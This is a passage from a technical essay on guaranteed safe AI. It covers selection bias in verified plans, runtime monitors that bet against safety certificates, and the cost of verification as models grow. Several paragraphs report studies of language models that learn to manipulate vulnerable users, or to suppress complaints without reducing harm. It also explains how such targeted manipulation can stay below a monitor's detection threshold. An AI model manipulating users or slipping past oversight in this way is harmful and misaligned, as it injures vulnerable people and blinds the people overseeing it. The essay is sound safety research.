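| 10 | 10⁻⁵·⁵ | 10⁻⁴ |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁷·² | 10⁻⁴ |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻⁸·⁹ | 10⁻⁴ |

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave this effect its name. It persists when some plans really are safer than others. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the average error in the winner's estimate:

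(1 − h²) × σ × κ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the estimates across plans, κ is the expected maximum of that many standard normal draws, and h² is the share of the estimates' variance that reflects real differences. If the true values of log₁₀ risk also have a standard deviation of 1, then h² is one half and σ is 1.41. The best-looking of 1,000 plans then appears to carry a risk of 10⁻⁸·⁶ and typically carries about 10⁻⁶·³. The search has found a plan some 200 times safer than the typical one, and the estimate exaggerates its safety by another factor of 200.

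Even a single plan is subject to selection if it must pass a check. Suppose its true risk is ten times the permitted limit and the estimates have the same error as before. The plan passes 16% of the time, and when it does, its estimated risk is too low by a factor of about 34 (1.53 orders of magnitude).

A proof does not prevent this, because the verifier may bound every plan's risk correctly within the model while the model's own errors differ from plan to plan. The corresponding problem in reinforcement learning is *model exploitation*, in which a policy optimized in a model does well there but badly in reality. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if it ranks one policy above another that is better in reality. For finite systems in which the agent can vary its policy continuously, the paper proves that every model is exploitable unless it ranks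 all policies correctly or all policies are equally good in either the model or reality. The theorem doesn't imply that the misranked policies differ by much or that a search will find them.

Experimental results are mixed. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compared predicted and actual returns on swinging up a two-link pendulum, with three training runs and ten test episodes for each. The differences were small, probably because the planner looked only a short way ahead and replanned at every step. In *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues trained a small language model to propose sequences in a synthetic version of biomolecular design, using feedback on its earlier proposals. When they did not limit how far the policy could move, the share of proposals violating the feasibility constraint quickly rose above 80%. This was a failure of optimization under a constraint, not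 of a learned world model, but it shows how fast an optimized policy can leave the region where its developers know it is safe.

### Correcting for selection

Smith and Winkler propose Bayesian methods to correct the estimates. In the example with real differences between plans, this means moving each estimate halfway toward the average, which gives the right typical value of 10⁻⁶·³. But the correction requires knowing how much of the variation among estimates is real.

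A more cautious method raises every estimate until, with 95% confidence, all 1,000 are at or above the true risks. If the errors are independent and normal, each estimate must rise by 3.89 standard deviations, which moves the lowest one in the table's example from 10⁻⁷·² to about 4.5 × 10⁻⁴. That bound is true but weaker than every plan's true risk of 10⁻⁴, and calculating it requires knowing the size and shape of the model's errors.

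Checking the chosen plan with a second model avoids the bias if the two models' errors are independent. Fitting the models to separate halves of one dataset may not make their errors independent. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a model is accurate on average and stable from sample to sample but still overstates the value of the decision it recommends. The error comes from the fitting method, so a model fitted to the other half of the data has the same error.

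### Systems that gain by shifting their own inputs

The optimal coin forecast lowers its loss by making the coin more lopsided. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies whether training can produce such behavior. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's inputs that the system itself causes, as when a recommender alters what its users like. The shift may be only a side effect, but training can also reward it.

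Their test was a game in which giving up some reward now makes later rewards larger. The learners were supposed to consider only the immediate reward, so they should never have given any of it up. When the researchers added an outer training loop that copied the most successful learners, some learners began to do so. They stopped when the researchers moved learners between copies of the environment, so that no learner benefited from its own influence.

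*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) reports related behavior in language models trained on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating the others properly. Averaging the models' behavior over all users could easily hide this manipulation.

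Training can undermine a guarantee by pushing the transition law in whatever direction improves the score. Suppose a specification limits complaints, and the agent can make users less likely to complain. Training then favors agents that reduce complaints without reducing harm, but in a model fitted to earlier users, complaints still reliably indicate harm. Freezing the policy after verification prevents further learning but doesn't remove strategies the policy has already learned.

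### Adding the reaction to the model

If modelers can describe how people adapt, they can include the adaptation in the state, which makes the transition law fixed again. In the room, the extra variable is the loss through the window, which moves toward 0.2 + 0.5θ after a change in θ. An ordinary certificate can then bound the failure probability during and after the adaptation. Cai and colleagues note more generally that if the data distribution depends on its own previous value and on the deployed model, a linear approximation turns the problem into an ordinary linear control system.

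This keeps the full strength of a certificate, but someone has to supply the adaptation rule. For self-driving cars, the rule would have to describe how people's driving changes over years of experience with the cars, and data on that do not exist before deployment.

A worst-case model requires less knowledge. Suppose the engineer sets θ = 0.2 and knows only that the loss will stay between 0 and 0.4. The room then fails within 100 steps with probability at most 2 × 10⁻⁵, even if the occupants change their behavior at every step. This bound is over three million times weaker than the original certificate, but it still holds after the occupants adapt. An ambiguity set can cover adaptation in the same way if it contains every law that deployment might produce.

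A middle course, taken from game theory, is to assume that people respond in their own interest. Perdomo and colleagues show that when people adjust their data to get a better decision, the performatively optimal model is a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, the best choice for a player who moves first and anticipates the others' replies. The resulting bound can be much tighter than the worst-case bound, but it fails if the assumptions are wrong about what people want or how hard it is for them to change their data.

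### Limiting and spreading out the change

Another approach is to keep the new policy close to one with a known record. Prinster and colleagues limit how much more likely the new policy can be than a trusted policy to take any given action. They start with a very strict limit and relax it as long as the estimated risk, with an allowance for the next case, stays within the target. The method addresses the selection effect directly by bounding the average risk of the policy it selects, up to a term that depends on how much one data point can change the limit.

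A guarantee that relies on keeping the agent's actions close to those of a trusted policy assumes that the environment stays the same. Limiting changes in the agent's actions does not limit how strongly people react to them. The limit also weakens over long sequences. If each of 100 actions may be 10% more likely than under the trusted policy, a particular sequence of them may be nearly 14,000 times as likely.

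Gradual deployment can account for people's reactions. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, begin with a decision threshold so cautious that it causes no loss, then lower it in steps. At each step, they choose the lowest threshold λ for which

measured risk + statistical margin + τ × (previous threshold − λ) ≤ α,

where α is the permitted risk. The measured risk comes from data collected under the previous threshold, and the term with τ allows for people's reaction to the change. If τ is at least as large as the true sensitivity, then with high probability the risk stays within α at every step, on the data that each new threshold itself produces. This is a bound under the right law, obtained without a model of why people react.

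In a test on simulated credit applicants who altered their applications to gain approval, the method used 2,000 samples per step and kept the share of applicants who were automatically approved and then fell seriously behind on payments at or below the 30% target. Much lower targets would need far more data. With 2,000 samples per step and up to 100 steps, a standard inequality gives a statistical margin of about 4 percentage points, so such a rollout could not certify a risk close to one in a million.

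The method also depends on τ, which has to come from domain knowledge, and on samples that reflect people's full reaction to the previous step. If drivers take two years to become more aggressive, a rollout that advances every month will finish before the change appears in the data.

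## Detecting during operation that the model is wrong

A model that was accurate when engineers verified a system can become wrong later, as people adapt or parts wear out. Proponents of guaranteed safe AI offer a *runtime monitor* as the main safeguard, which compares observations during operation with the model's predictions and raises an alarm when they don't match. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest disabling the AI system and handing control to a backup if there are signs that its world model is inaccurate. Since the model predicts some randomness, the designer needs a rule for how large a mismatch should trigger the alarm.

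### Betting against a certificate

Giacobbe and colleagues developed a rule for checking during operation whether a supermartingale certificate's condition holds. The condition is that the certificate's value must fall by a required amount on average. An algorithm treats this condition as a hypothesis and bets against it, starting with a wealth of 1. If its wealth grows large, that is evidence that the condition has failed.

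The example is the robot described earlier, whose distance to its target must fall by 0.005 per step on average. It starts at a distance of 10 and stops once it is within 1. The hill between distances 7 and 3 makes slips more likely.

After each step, the algorithm subtracts the permitted change from the observed one and scales the result to get a score. A slip scores 3/4 and a forward step scores −1/4. Before the next step, the algorithm picks a stake λ between 0 and 1, and the step then multiplies its wealth by

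1 + λ × score.

On flat ground the average score is 0.25 × 3/4 − 0.75 × 1/4 = 0, so no choice of stakes makes the wealth grow in expectation. If the robot slips half the time, the average score is 1/4, and well-chosen stakes make the wealth grow.

The alarm goes off when the wealth reaches 1/δ. As long as the condition holds, the chance that this ever happens is at most δ, by Ville's inequality. The certificates themselves rest on the same gambler's argument, applied here to the wealth of someone who bets against them. With δ = 0.05, the alarm threshold is 20, and the chance of a false alarm is at most 5% even if the robot runs forever and the algorithm checks after every step.

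The theorem does not limit missed faults. An algorithm that always stakes zero satisfies it perfectly and never raises an alarm.

### How long detection takes

Suppose the robot's slip probability jumps from 0.25 to 0.5, and δ = 0.01. For someone who knew the new probability, the best bet would double the wealth on each slip and remove a third of it on each forward step. On flat ground this bet is fair, because 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 2/3 = 1. After the fault, the logarithm of the wealth grows by an average of

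0.5 × ln 2 + 0.5 × ln(2/3) ≈ 0.144

per step. The wealth therefore reaches 100 after about ln(100)/0.144 = 32 steps. *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* (2025) proves that, for small δ, no test with the same limit on false alarms can do substantially better.

Smaller faults take much longer to detect. If the slip probability rises only to 0.275, detection takes about 2,800 steps by the same calculation, but the robot reaches its target after about 2,000.

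A real monitor does not know the size of the fault, so it has to choose its stakes from past scores. Giacobbe and colleagues proved that if the average score stays at or above ε, a suitable constant stake raises the alarm with probability at least 1 − γ within

(8/ε²) × ln(1/(δργ))

steps, where ρ is the wealth behind that stake when the fault begins. For the robot that slips half the time, with ρ = 1 and a detection probability of 95%, this is about 970 steps. A violation a tenth as strong needs a hundred times as many. In their hill experiments, which also included gentler hills, median delays ranged from about 440 to 670 steps after the robot reached the hill, depending on how the monitor weighted past scores.

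They also disturbed three standard control systems, with δ = 0.05 and up to 32,768 observations per run. One monitor weighted all past scores equally, and another gave more weight to scores from similar states. The table gives the number of runs, out of 50, in which each monitor raised an alarm.

| Fault | Steps violating the condition | Equal weights | Similar states | Median delay, similar states |
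|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building heater 8% weaker | 25% | 0 | 50 | 3,043 |
| Building heater 12% weaker | 38% | 0 | 50 | 732 |
| Water tanks, bursts of inflow in 35% of steps | 5.5% | 0 | 0 | – |
| Water tanks, bursts of inflow in 45% of steps | 11% | 0 | 34 | 28,507 |
| Motion controller's feedback 5% weaker | 100% | 19 | 16 | – |
| Motion controller's feedback 20% weaker | 100% | 50 | 50 | 2,264 |

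In the building and the tanks, the condition failed in some states but held on average over the run, so the monitor with equal weights did not detect the failures. The 5% loss of feedback violated the condition at every step, but both monitors missed it in most runs because the effect was small compared with the noise.

Across all the disturbed control settings, the monitor that favored similar states raised an alarm in 83.8% of runs, compared with 29.7% for the one that used equal weights. For 16 neural controllers with learned certificates, the figures were 43.1% and 10.7%. Nobody had verified those certificates for the slowed-down dynamics used in the test, so some of these alarms may not have been caused by the added disturbances. Brief faults were hard to detect. In one example run, a fault lasted 256 observations and none of the six monitors shown raised an alarm.

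### Choosing what to monitor

Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, extended betting to models with ambiguity sets, where a bet must be fair under every distribution in the set. They proved that, for a broad class of these models, any monitor with a valid limit on false alarms can be matched by a betting monitor that has the same limit and raises its alarm no later.

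In one example, an agent moves along a line of 13 cells. The model gives each intended move a success probability between 65% and 85%, but an unmodeled wind makes moves to the right succeed 95% of the time and moves to the left 55%. When the agent mostly tried to go left, the best possible test, which used the true success probabilities, needed about 130 steps to detect that the model was wrong at δ = 0.05. If the model had fixed the probability at 75%, such a test would need only about 30. A larger ambiguity set makes a guarantee more likely to be true, but a false guarantee then takes longer to detect.

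Three monitors that had to learn their bets took longer to detect that the model was wrong. The one that learned about every cell and action separately took about 2,100 steps. The one that used only the probabilities the model had assigned to the observed outcomes took about 1,200, and the one that also used the agent's position took about 350.

When the agent chose left and right equally often, the monitor that used only predicted probabilities could not detect the wind. Attempts to go right failed 5% of the time and attempts to go left failed 45% of the time, so the overall failure rate was 25%, exactly what the model predicts.

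The same cancellation or dilution can hide a fault in an AI system that treats some users differently. Suppose 5% of conversations normally end in a certain bad outcome, and a manipulative agent raises this to 50% for the 2% of users who are vulnerable. The overall rate rises only to 5.9%, and the best test at δ = 0.01 needs about 5,700 conversations to detect the increase. A test restricted to vulnerable users needs about six of their conversations, which occur in about 280 conversations overall, but it requires knowing which users are vulnerable.

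### An accident without warning

In the one-room example, gusts strike once in 10,000 steps. Until the first gust, the temperature readings look exactly as the calm model predicts, so no test can detect the error. The first gust is overwhelming evidence that the model is wrong, but it also makes the room unsafe. The chance of failure within 100 steps is therefore about 1%, with or without a monitor.

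A monitor could still prevent later accidents. If 1,000 rooms have the same kind of window, about ten of the windows will fail within 100 steps. If the first failure leads someone to close all the windows, the other nine or so failures may never happen. This is useful only when society can tolerate the first accident, which rules out catastrophes.

Near misses would also help show that the model is wrong. A disturbance of 0.6 degrees usually leaves the room safe, but under the calm model one should occur only about once in 500 million steps. If gusts of that size were ten times as common as dangerous ones, the first gust of either kind would be a harmless warning in ten cases out of eleven.

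Engineers can also monitor the model's assumptions directly. Dalrymple and colleagues propose this for self-driving cars, where monitors would check that the car is still in the conditions engineers designed it for and trigger a backup action before it leaves them. In the room, a sensor on the window could raise an alarm before any gust arrives, but only if somebody had already realized that the window matters.

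Even when the model is right, a monitor that detects failed certificates may not warn of a collision. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* that a system can move toward the unsafe region without triggering their monitor, as long as its movements remain consistent with the certificate. A certificate that allows an 8% chance of failure can still hold when some runs fail, and those runs may not look suspicious beforehand.

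### Does a guarantee make monitoring pointless?

Hatfield-Dodds considers runtime monitoring an excellent idea but argues that it would be pointless if developers believed they had a guarantee. Ammann treats it as a further layer of defense. One of her examples is a table-tennis robot trained in a simulation that models the bat's soft rubber as a few springs. Nobody has proved a limit on the error of this approximation, but a monitor could detect when real shots deviate from the simulation and switch to a backup controller.

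The disagreement is partly about the word "guarantee". A certified probability is conditional on the model, so one can consistently trust the proof and still monitor the model. In Ord and colleagues' formula, the proof limits the risk if the model is adequate, and monitoring can reduce the risk if it is not. Monitoring therefore has some value unless the model is certain to be adequate.

Hatfield-Dodds's objection does apply to anyone who presents the certified number as the total risk. In the earlier example with a 0.1% chance of an inadequate model, nearly all of the 10⁻⁴ risk comes from cases the proof does not cover. Safety then depends largely on the monitor and the backup, and the theorem about false alarms does not establish how many failures they prevent in those cases.

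### What a combined bound would need

A bound for the whole system, including the monitor and the backup, would have to cover false alarms, missed faults and failures of the backup. By adding up the ways in which harm can occur, we get a total probability of at most

p + δb + w(h + b′).

Here p is the certified failure probability, b is the chance that the backup fails after a false alarm, and w is the probability that the model is wrong. If the model is wrong, h is the chance of harm before any alarm, including cases where no alarm ever comes, and b′ is the chance that the backup fails after an alarm.

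For example, if w = 0.1%, h = 1% and b′ = 1%, the last term is 2 × 10⁻⁵. With δ = 1% and b = 0.01%, false alarms add 10⁻⁶. The total is about a fifth of the 10⁻⁴ without monitoring. Getting below one in a million would require h and b′ to total less than 0.1%, and false alarms to contribute less than they do here.

The false-alarm limit δ is the easiest part to control. If a million copies of the robot share a total limit of 1%, each copy gets δ = 10⁻⁸, and the ideal detection time rises only from 32 steps to 128.

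The value of h depends on how dangerous the system is while the evidence builds up. If a fault creates a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm per step, 32 steps of delay give a 0.3% chance of harm, while 3,000 steps give 26%. The best case is therefore a fault that strongly disturbs the monitored variables long before it becomes dangerous, such as a bearing that vibrates for weeks before it breaks. A limit on h would have to hold for every fault that might occur, which again requires a list of possible faults or a limit on how fast they can develop.

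Lowering the threshold makes alarms come earlier but causes more false alarms. Cao and colleagues tried a threshold that started at about 7.4 and rose to 20 over 400 steps, which raised the proven limit on the chance of a false alarm in a run from 5% to about 14%. They also show that no threshold fixed in advance can drop below 1/δ and still guarantee the limit δ in every case.

The backup has to work from whatever state the system is in at the time of the alarm. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) proves that a system remains safe after a violation if the backup returns it to a state that passes the monitor's check. In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023), the controller prepares for an alarm by computing a fallback plan at each step. The plan will reach a recovery region within a fixed number of steps under any disturbances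 within a given range. When the monitor detects a fault in perception, the system carries out the plan it has already computed. In the recovery region, a policy that uses only separate fallback measurements takes over.

That independence matters because an alarm means that some assumption has probably failed. If the backup's safety proof uses the same assumption, that proof fails when the system needs the backup. In the room, a backup that assumes disturbances are small does not protect against gusts, but closing the window does.

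Alarms can help in practice even without a combined bound. Cao and colleagues tested their monitor on a neural network that controls a robot from camera images and written instructions. Having the alarm trigger a prepared intervention reduced the number of unsafe runs, and the monitoring took only 0.43 milliseconds per step.

### Which failures of general agents give early signs?

Betting tests can also assess AI agents without a detailed world model. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) uses them to certify the reliability of multi-agent systems. A team can check the evidence after every mission and stop whenever it likes, and the missions need not be independent. But the tests don't reduce the evidence required, so ruling out a failure rate of one in a million still takes about 3 million failure-free missions.

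Failures that recur in many small interactions are the most likely to give early signs. If users gradually check an agent's work less carefully, they will correct it less often. If a software update changes how a tool behaves, the agent's predictions about that tool will become less accurate. In both cases, a monitor can collect evidence from thousands of minor deviations before a serious one occurs, but only if someone has chosen to record the relevant variable.

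Like the gust, a single irrevocable act can come without warning. An agent might send thousands of harmless emails and then one that contains dangerous instructions. Checking each email before it is sent might stop the dangerous one, but that is the verifier's original task, and monitoring does not make it easier.

Delayed harm is also hard to catch. If an agent's advice causes damage six months later, a monitor that measures damage cannot detect the problem any sooner, however good its statistics. In the meantime, the agent will have given the same advice to everyone else who asked.

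Other failures, like the carbon monoxide and the battery fire in the earlier examples, never affect the monitored variables, and an agent that discourages complaints can make its record look better. To detect such problems, the monitor would need a measure of harm that the agent cannot influence, such as independent inspections of a random sample of cases.

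## How verification cost grows with the size of the model

A model that could describe carbon monoxide, battery fires and people's reactions would need far more variables than the one-room example, which has one. With most verification methods for general systems, each added variable multiplies the computation required.

### Dividing the state space into cells

A *finite abstraction* replaces a continuous system with a model that has finitely many states. For the room, we can divide the safe range from −1 to 1 into 20 cells, each 0.1 wide, and add one more state for everything unsafe. We then need the probability of moving from each cell to each state. If the deviation is between 0 and 0.1, the expected next deviation is between 0 and 0.05, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The chance of staying in that cell is 34.1% from its lower edge and 38.3% from its upper edge, so we record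 the interval between these two values.

Doing this for every pair of cells gives an interval Markov decision process, which *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes as a standard form for such abstractions. The worst-case recursion explained earlier then bounds the probability of success. This bound also holds for the continuous system, because the intervals contain the true probabilities from every state in a cell.

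If engineers do not know the transition law, they can estimate the intervals from data. In *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems*, Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues (2026) start from records of a state, an action and the next state. They use known Lipschitz constants to expand each recorded next state into a box that contains every place the system could have gone from the same cell under the same disturbance. The number of boxes wholly inside a destination cell gives a lower limit on the transition probability, and the number that touch the cell gives an upper limit.

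The difficulty is the number of cells. With 20 cells per axis, two variables give 400 cells, six give 6.4 × 10⁷ and ten give about 10¹³. The transition table is even larger, because it holds a lower and an upper limit for every pair of cells and every action. The table below gives the number of transition-table entries for a single action.

| Variables | Cells | Entries in the full table | Entries in a factored table |
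|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 | 3.2 × 10⁵ | 3.2 × 10⁴ |
| 4 | 160,000 | 5.1 × 10¹⁰ | 2.6 × 10⁷ |
| 6 | 6.4 × 10⁷ | 8.2 × 10¹⁵ | 1.5 × 10¹⁰ |
| 10 | 1.0 × 10¹³ | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | 4.1 × 10¹⁵ |

At eight bytes per entry, the full table for six variables would take about 66 petabytes. This growth is known as the *curse of dimensionality*, or state explosion. Halving the width of the cells for greater precision multiplies their number by 4 with two variables and by 1,024 with ten.

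The last column shows the saving that Nazeri and colleagues achieve with a *factored* model, which stores the probabilities for each variable separately and multiplies them when needed. This works only if the noise in each variable is independent of the noise in the others. On five test systems with up to four variables, the method used up to 23 times less memory than a full table and raised the certified probability by up to 25 percentage points.

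Factoring slows the growth but does not stop it. The recursion still needs a score for every cell, and 10¹³ scores would take up about 80 terabytes. The data requirements also grow, because each combination of cell and action needs its own samples. Four variables with 20 cells each and ten actions give 1.6 million combinations. If we want 99% confidence that all the limits are correct at once, showing that even one kind of transition has a probability below 1% takes about 2,400 samples without such a transition for each combination. That is 3.8 billion samples in total, or more than 7,000 years of readings at one a minute.

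Other methods trade off memory against time. One tool, AMYTISS, can save memory by recomputing each table entry when needed instead of storing the table, but this takes longer. Abate sees this trade-off as a general pattern, with current algorithms producing either small abstractions slowly or large ones quickly. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (2025) proposes a more precise kind of abstraction and notes that existing methods often work only for particular classes of system.

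### Certificates avoid the table but usually not the cells

A supermartingale certificate doesn't need a transition table. A neural network certificate with two hidden layers of 128 units has about 17,000 weights when the state has two variables, and each further variable adds only 128. Storing the certificate therefore takes little memory even for a large system.

The amount of computation again grows quickly when someone has to check that the certificate's conditions hold at every state. A few hundred grid points were enough for the one-room certificate. With one axis per room and 200 points per axis, two rooms would need 40,000 points and five rooms would need 3.2 × 10¹¹.

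The method in *Training with Hard Constraints* reduces the computation needed by splitting only the cells where the check fails and merging neighboring cells that pass easily. The paper reports results for similar systems with two to five variables, in which the average motion is linear and the noise depends on the state. From two variables to five, the number of cells rose from 607 to 342,208 and the computing time from 14 seconds to 32 hours, so each added variable multiplied the time by about 20 on average. If that continued, ten variables would take more than 11,000 years. Three measured increases are too few for a reliable forecast, but at this rate a computer a thousand times faster could handle only two or three more variables in the same time.

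The same paper's sampling method scales better, but its ten-variable certificate could fail in up to 0.013% of the state space. That share can still be a wide region, because a box covering 40% of each variable's range makes up only 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.01%, of a ten-dimensional space. If the samples are spread evenly, the certificate might fail throughout such a box without contradicting the statistical guarantee.

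Polynomial certificates don't need cells, because a solver can check their conditions algebraically. A polynomial of degree d in n variables has up to (n + d)!/(n! × d!) coefficients. For degree 6, this is 84 coefficients with three variables, 8,008 with ten and about 32 million with fifty. Mazouz and colleagues estimate that the computation grows with the cube of the number of coefficients in the worst case, so ten variables would take nearly 900,000 times as much computation as three, turning a minute into more than a year and a half. For a fixed degree, this growth is slower than exponential, but harder problems often need a higher degree. The method also requires a system that polynomials can describe or approximate.

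The size of the controller matters too, because a verifier has to bound the neural network's output in each cell, and these bounds tend to loosen as they pass through more layers. Mazouz and colleagues describe current verification methods for neural networks as restricted to simple architectures. A language model acting as the controller would be hard to verify even in a world with two variables.

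### What researchers have verified

*ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Abate, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2025) compares software tools on shared test problems. The table combines some of its results with those of the two certificate papers. The grid results give the probability from the best starting cell, while the last five rows cover every permitted starting state. The times come from different computers.

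| System | Variables | Horizon | Method | Certified probability | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol robot | 2 | Unlimited | Grid | 99.99% | 20 seconds |
| Automated anesthesia | 3 | 10 steps | Grid | 99.98% | 0.8 seconds |
| Building | 4 | 6 steps | Grid | 8.1% | 0.1 seconds |
| Building | 7 | 6 steps | Grid | below 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.8 hours |
| Road vehicle | 7 | Finite | Grid | 0 | 30 hours |
| Building | 4, reduced to 2 | 6 steps | Grid | 97.3% | 40 seconds |
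| Building | 7, reduced to 2 | 6 steps | Grid | 97.3% | 71 seconds |
| Chain of integrators | 3 | 5 steps | Polynomial certificate | 75% | 32 seconds |
| Room temperatures | 3 | 10 steps | Polynomial certificate | 74% | 1.7 hours |
| Linear motion, varying noise | 2 | Unlimited | Neural certificate | 95% | 14 seconds |
| Linear motion, varying noise | 5 | Unlimited | Neural certificate | 95% | 32 hours |
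| XV-15 aircraft | 3 | Unlimited | Neural certificate | 95% | 23 hours |

The two grids over seven variables produced useless bounds after hours of computation. For the vehicle, the cells were too wide. A cell counts as part of the target only if it lies entirely inside, and with five to seven cells per axis, none did. For the seven-variable building, the lower bound on the probability of success was almost 0 and the upper bound almost 1, so the result doesn't show whether the controller is safe. Memory was sufficient because the tool, IntervalMDP.jl, used a factored model, which took 781 megabytes where a full table would have taken about 3 petabytes.

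A different tool, SySCoRe, certified 97.3% for the seven-variable building in just over a minute. It first built a smaller, two-variable model whose output stays close to the temperature in the specification. The proof then has to account for the difference between the models. In the four-variable case, the tool allowed a small error in the temperature and a 0.54% chance per step that the models would drift further apart. Over six steps, that chance adds up to about 3%, roughly the gap between the certified probability and 100%.

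The comparison between the tools is not exact. Abate and colleagues warn that implementations differ on the correct equations for the seven-variable building. For the four-variable building, the full grid's task was to keep two temperatures in range, while SySCoRe's was to keep only one. SySCoRe also used 4 million cells, compared with 1,225 for the full grid. Even so, the results suggest that finding the two variables that matter can help more than a large amount of computing.

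Simulation scales much better because it follows individual runs and doesn't have to cover every state. The competition included a model of two cars changing lanes, each with five continuous variables. Researchers used a method designed for rare events to estimate a collision probability of 5.4 × 10⁻⁷ in a setting where ordinary simulation had produced no collisions. But this is a statistical estimate for one scenario, not a proven bound, and it depends on the model as much as a proof does.

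### Linear and specially structured systems

The largest system in the competition's benchmark collection is a linear chain of integrators with 50 variables. If a linear system has a linear controller and normally distributed noise, its state is normally distributed after any number of steps. For 50 variables, matrix arithmetic gives the 50 means and 1,275 variances and covariances that determine this distribution. We can then calculate the chance that each variable leaves its safe range at each step and add up the results, as in the direct calculation for one room. A neural controller generally makes the closed loop nonlinear, so this calculation no longer applies. In 2025, the tools entered for this benchmark ran versions with two and three variables.

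A sewage plant model in the same collection has 11 continuous variables and 35 discrete states. One tool computed a rare event's probability as 9.7 × 10⁻⁷ in about a tenth of a second, because the model contains only one random variable. Once that variable is fixed, the rest of the model is deterministic, so the tool integrates over only one dimension. Another tool computed an upper bound of 9.2 × 10⁻⁷ for the same case, slightly below the first tool's value, so either their models differed or one result was wrong.

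Nonlinear systems can be hard to verify even with few variables. In *Training with Hard Constraints*, training a controller and certificate for the Lorenz system, a chaotic system with three variables, took 68,502 cells and four hours. Verifying the linear-motion system, which also has three variables, took 7,319 cells and 11 minutes. Part of the difference arises because the Lorenz run also trained the controller, but the number of variables alone does not determine how many cells or how much time a system needs.

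### The size of AI world models

The world models that AI researchers train are much larger. A learned video simulator predicts the next frame from earlier frames and an action, and one color frame of 1,280 by 720 pixels consists of about 2.8 million numbers. The largest system in the table for which a full set of cells gave a useful bound has five variables, so a single frame has more than half a million times as many.

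Many simulators compress the frames first. DreamerV2, an agent that learned to play Atari games inside its own simulator, represented part of each state by 32 variables with 32 possible values each. This part is already finite, so nobody has to divide it into cells, but it can take 32³², or about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸, values.

A language model can also serve as a simulator by describing what would happen after an action. The state is then the text so far. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words and word fragments), there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 1,000 tokens.

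These figures exaggerate the gap in some ways. A video of a pendulum has millions of pixels per frame, but the pendulum's angle and speed are enough to predict its motion. Neighboring pixels usually resemble each other, and most possible texts are gibberish that will never occur. A specification may also depend on very little of the state, as with the building whose seven variables reduced to two.

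In another way, they understate it. Dividing a space into cells works because nearby states behave similarly, and a Lipschitz constant measures how similarly. Text has no comparable guarantee. Adding the word "not" to an instruction can reverse its effect, so a verifier cannot check one text and extend the result to all texts that differ by one word. It would need another reason to group texts, such as a proven fact about how the simulator responds to them.

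### Do the benchmarks rule out larger systems?

For general nonlinear systems, the number of variables that verification can handle has grown slowly. The 2008 work on probabilistic safety used room heating as its example, and a three-variable version is still a test problem in 2026. If verifying a general agent required covering its state space with cells, no plausible increase in computing power would be enough.

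However, small test problems are weaker evidence than they seem. Researchers keep them partly to compare tools, and the competition added simplified versions so that more tools could take part. The benchmarks also mostly test automatic methods that use little knowledge of the particular system, so they do not show how large a system people could verify if they understood its structure.

Such a proof can cover a building with 50 rooms in a row, where each room's next deviation is 0.4 times its own, plus 0.05 times that of each neighbor, plus normal noise with standard deviation 0.1. A grid with 20 cells per room would have about 10⁶⁵ cells. But as long as every room is within 1 degree of its target, each room's expected next deviation is at most 0.4 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.5 degrees. A room can then become unsafe at the next step only if the noise reaches at least 0.5 degrees, or five standard deviations,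 in one direction. The chance of this is less than 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. Summing over 50 rooms and 100 steps gives a failure probability of at most 0.14% for the whole building.

This proof treats each room's entire safe range as one cell and takes a few lines, regardless of the number of rooms. For a single room, it gives a bound of 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ over 100 steps, about five million times weaker than the exponential certificate's 5.5 × 10⁻¹². If the specification requires only 99.9%, the coarse model is good enough.

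The proof is also *compositional*: it verifies each part separately under an assumption about the others. Each room is safe for one more step if its neighbors are safe now. The method fails if the parts influence one another too strongly. If the neighbors' weights were 0.3 instead of 0.05, a room's expected next deviation could be almost 1 degree, and the bound on its chance of becoming unsafe would rise to about one half per step. Control theorists have several conditions that make such arguments valid. Nazeri and colleagues note that the usefulness of these conditions depends on how the parts connect, how large each part is and what the specification requires.

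Tasks can also be divided in time. In 2023, Žikelić and colleagues extended their method to tasks with several stages, each with its own controller and certificate. If every stage ends in a region where the next one may begin, the success probabilities multiply. When each stage has a 99% chance of success, a ten-stage task has a little over a 90% chance and a hundred-stage task less than 37%, so a long task needs very reliable stages.

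This approach suits some parts of an AI agent's surroundings. If a payment system blocks any total above $100, a proof about the agent's spending needs only the running total, however complicated the agent is. Connections that run through people are harder to limit. Someone might combine a harmless-looking email from the agent with a program it wrote elsewhere, and a proof that treated the two separately would depend on the assumption that combining them does no harm. Many of the harms that matter most for a general agent arise this way.

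### How much can AI help?

In August 2024, one critic of guaranteed safe AI accepted that AI would probably help prove theorems, but argued that most of the difficulty lay in modeling and specification. Experts had already spent millions of hours on physics, biology and brain mapping without producing models good enough for strong guarantees, so the critic argued that adding many AI systems at the level of a human expert would not bring a breakthrough soon, and that superintelligence might, but too late.

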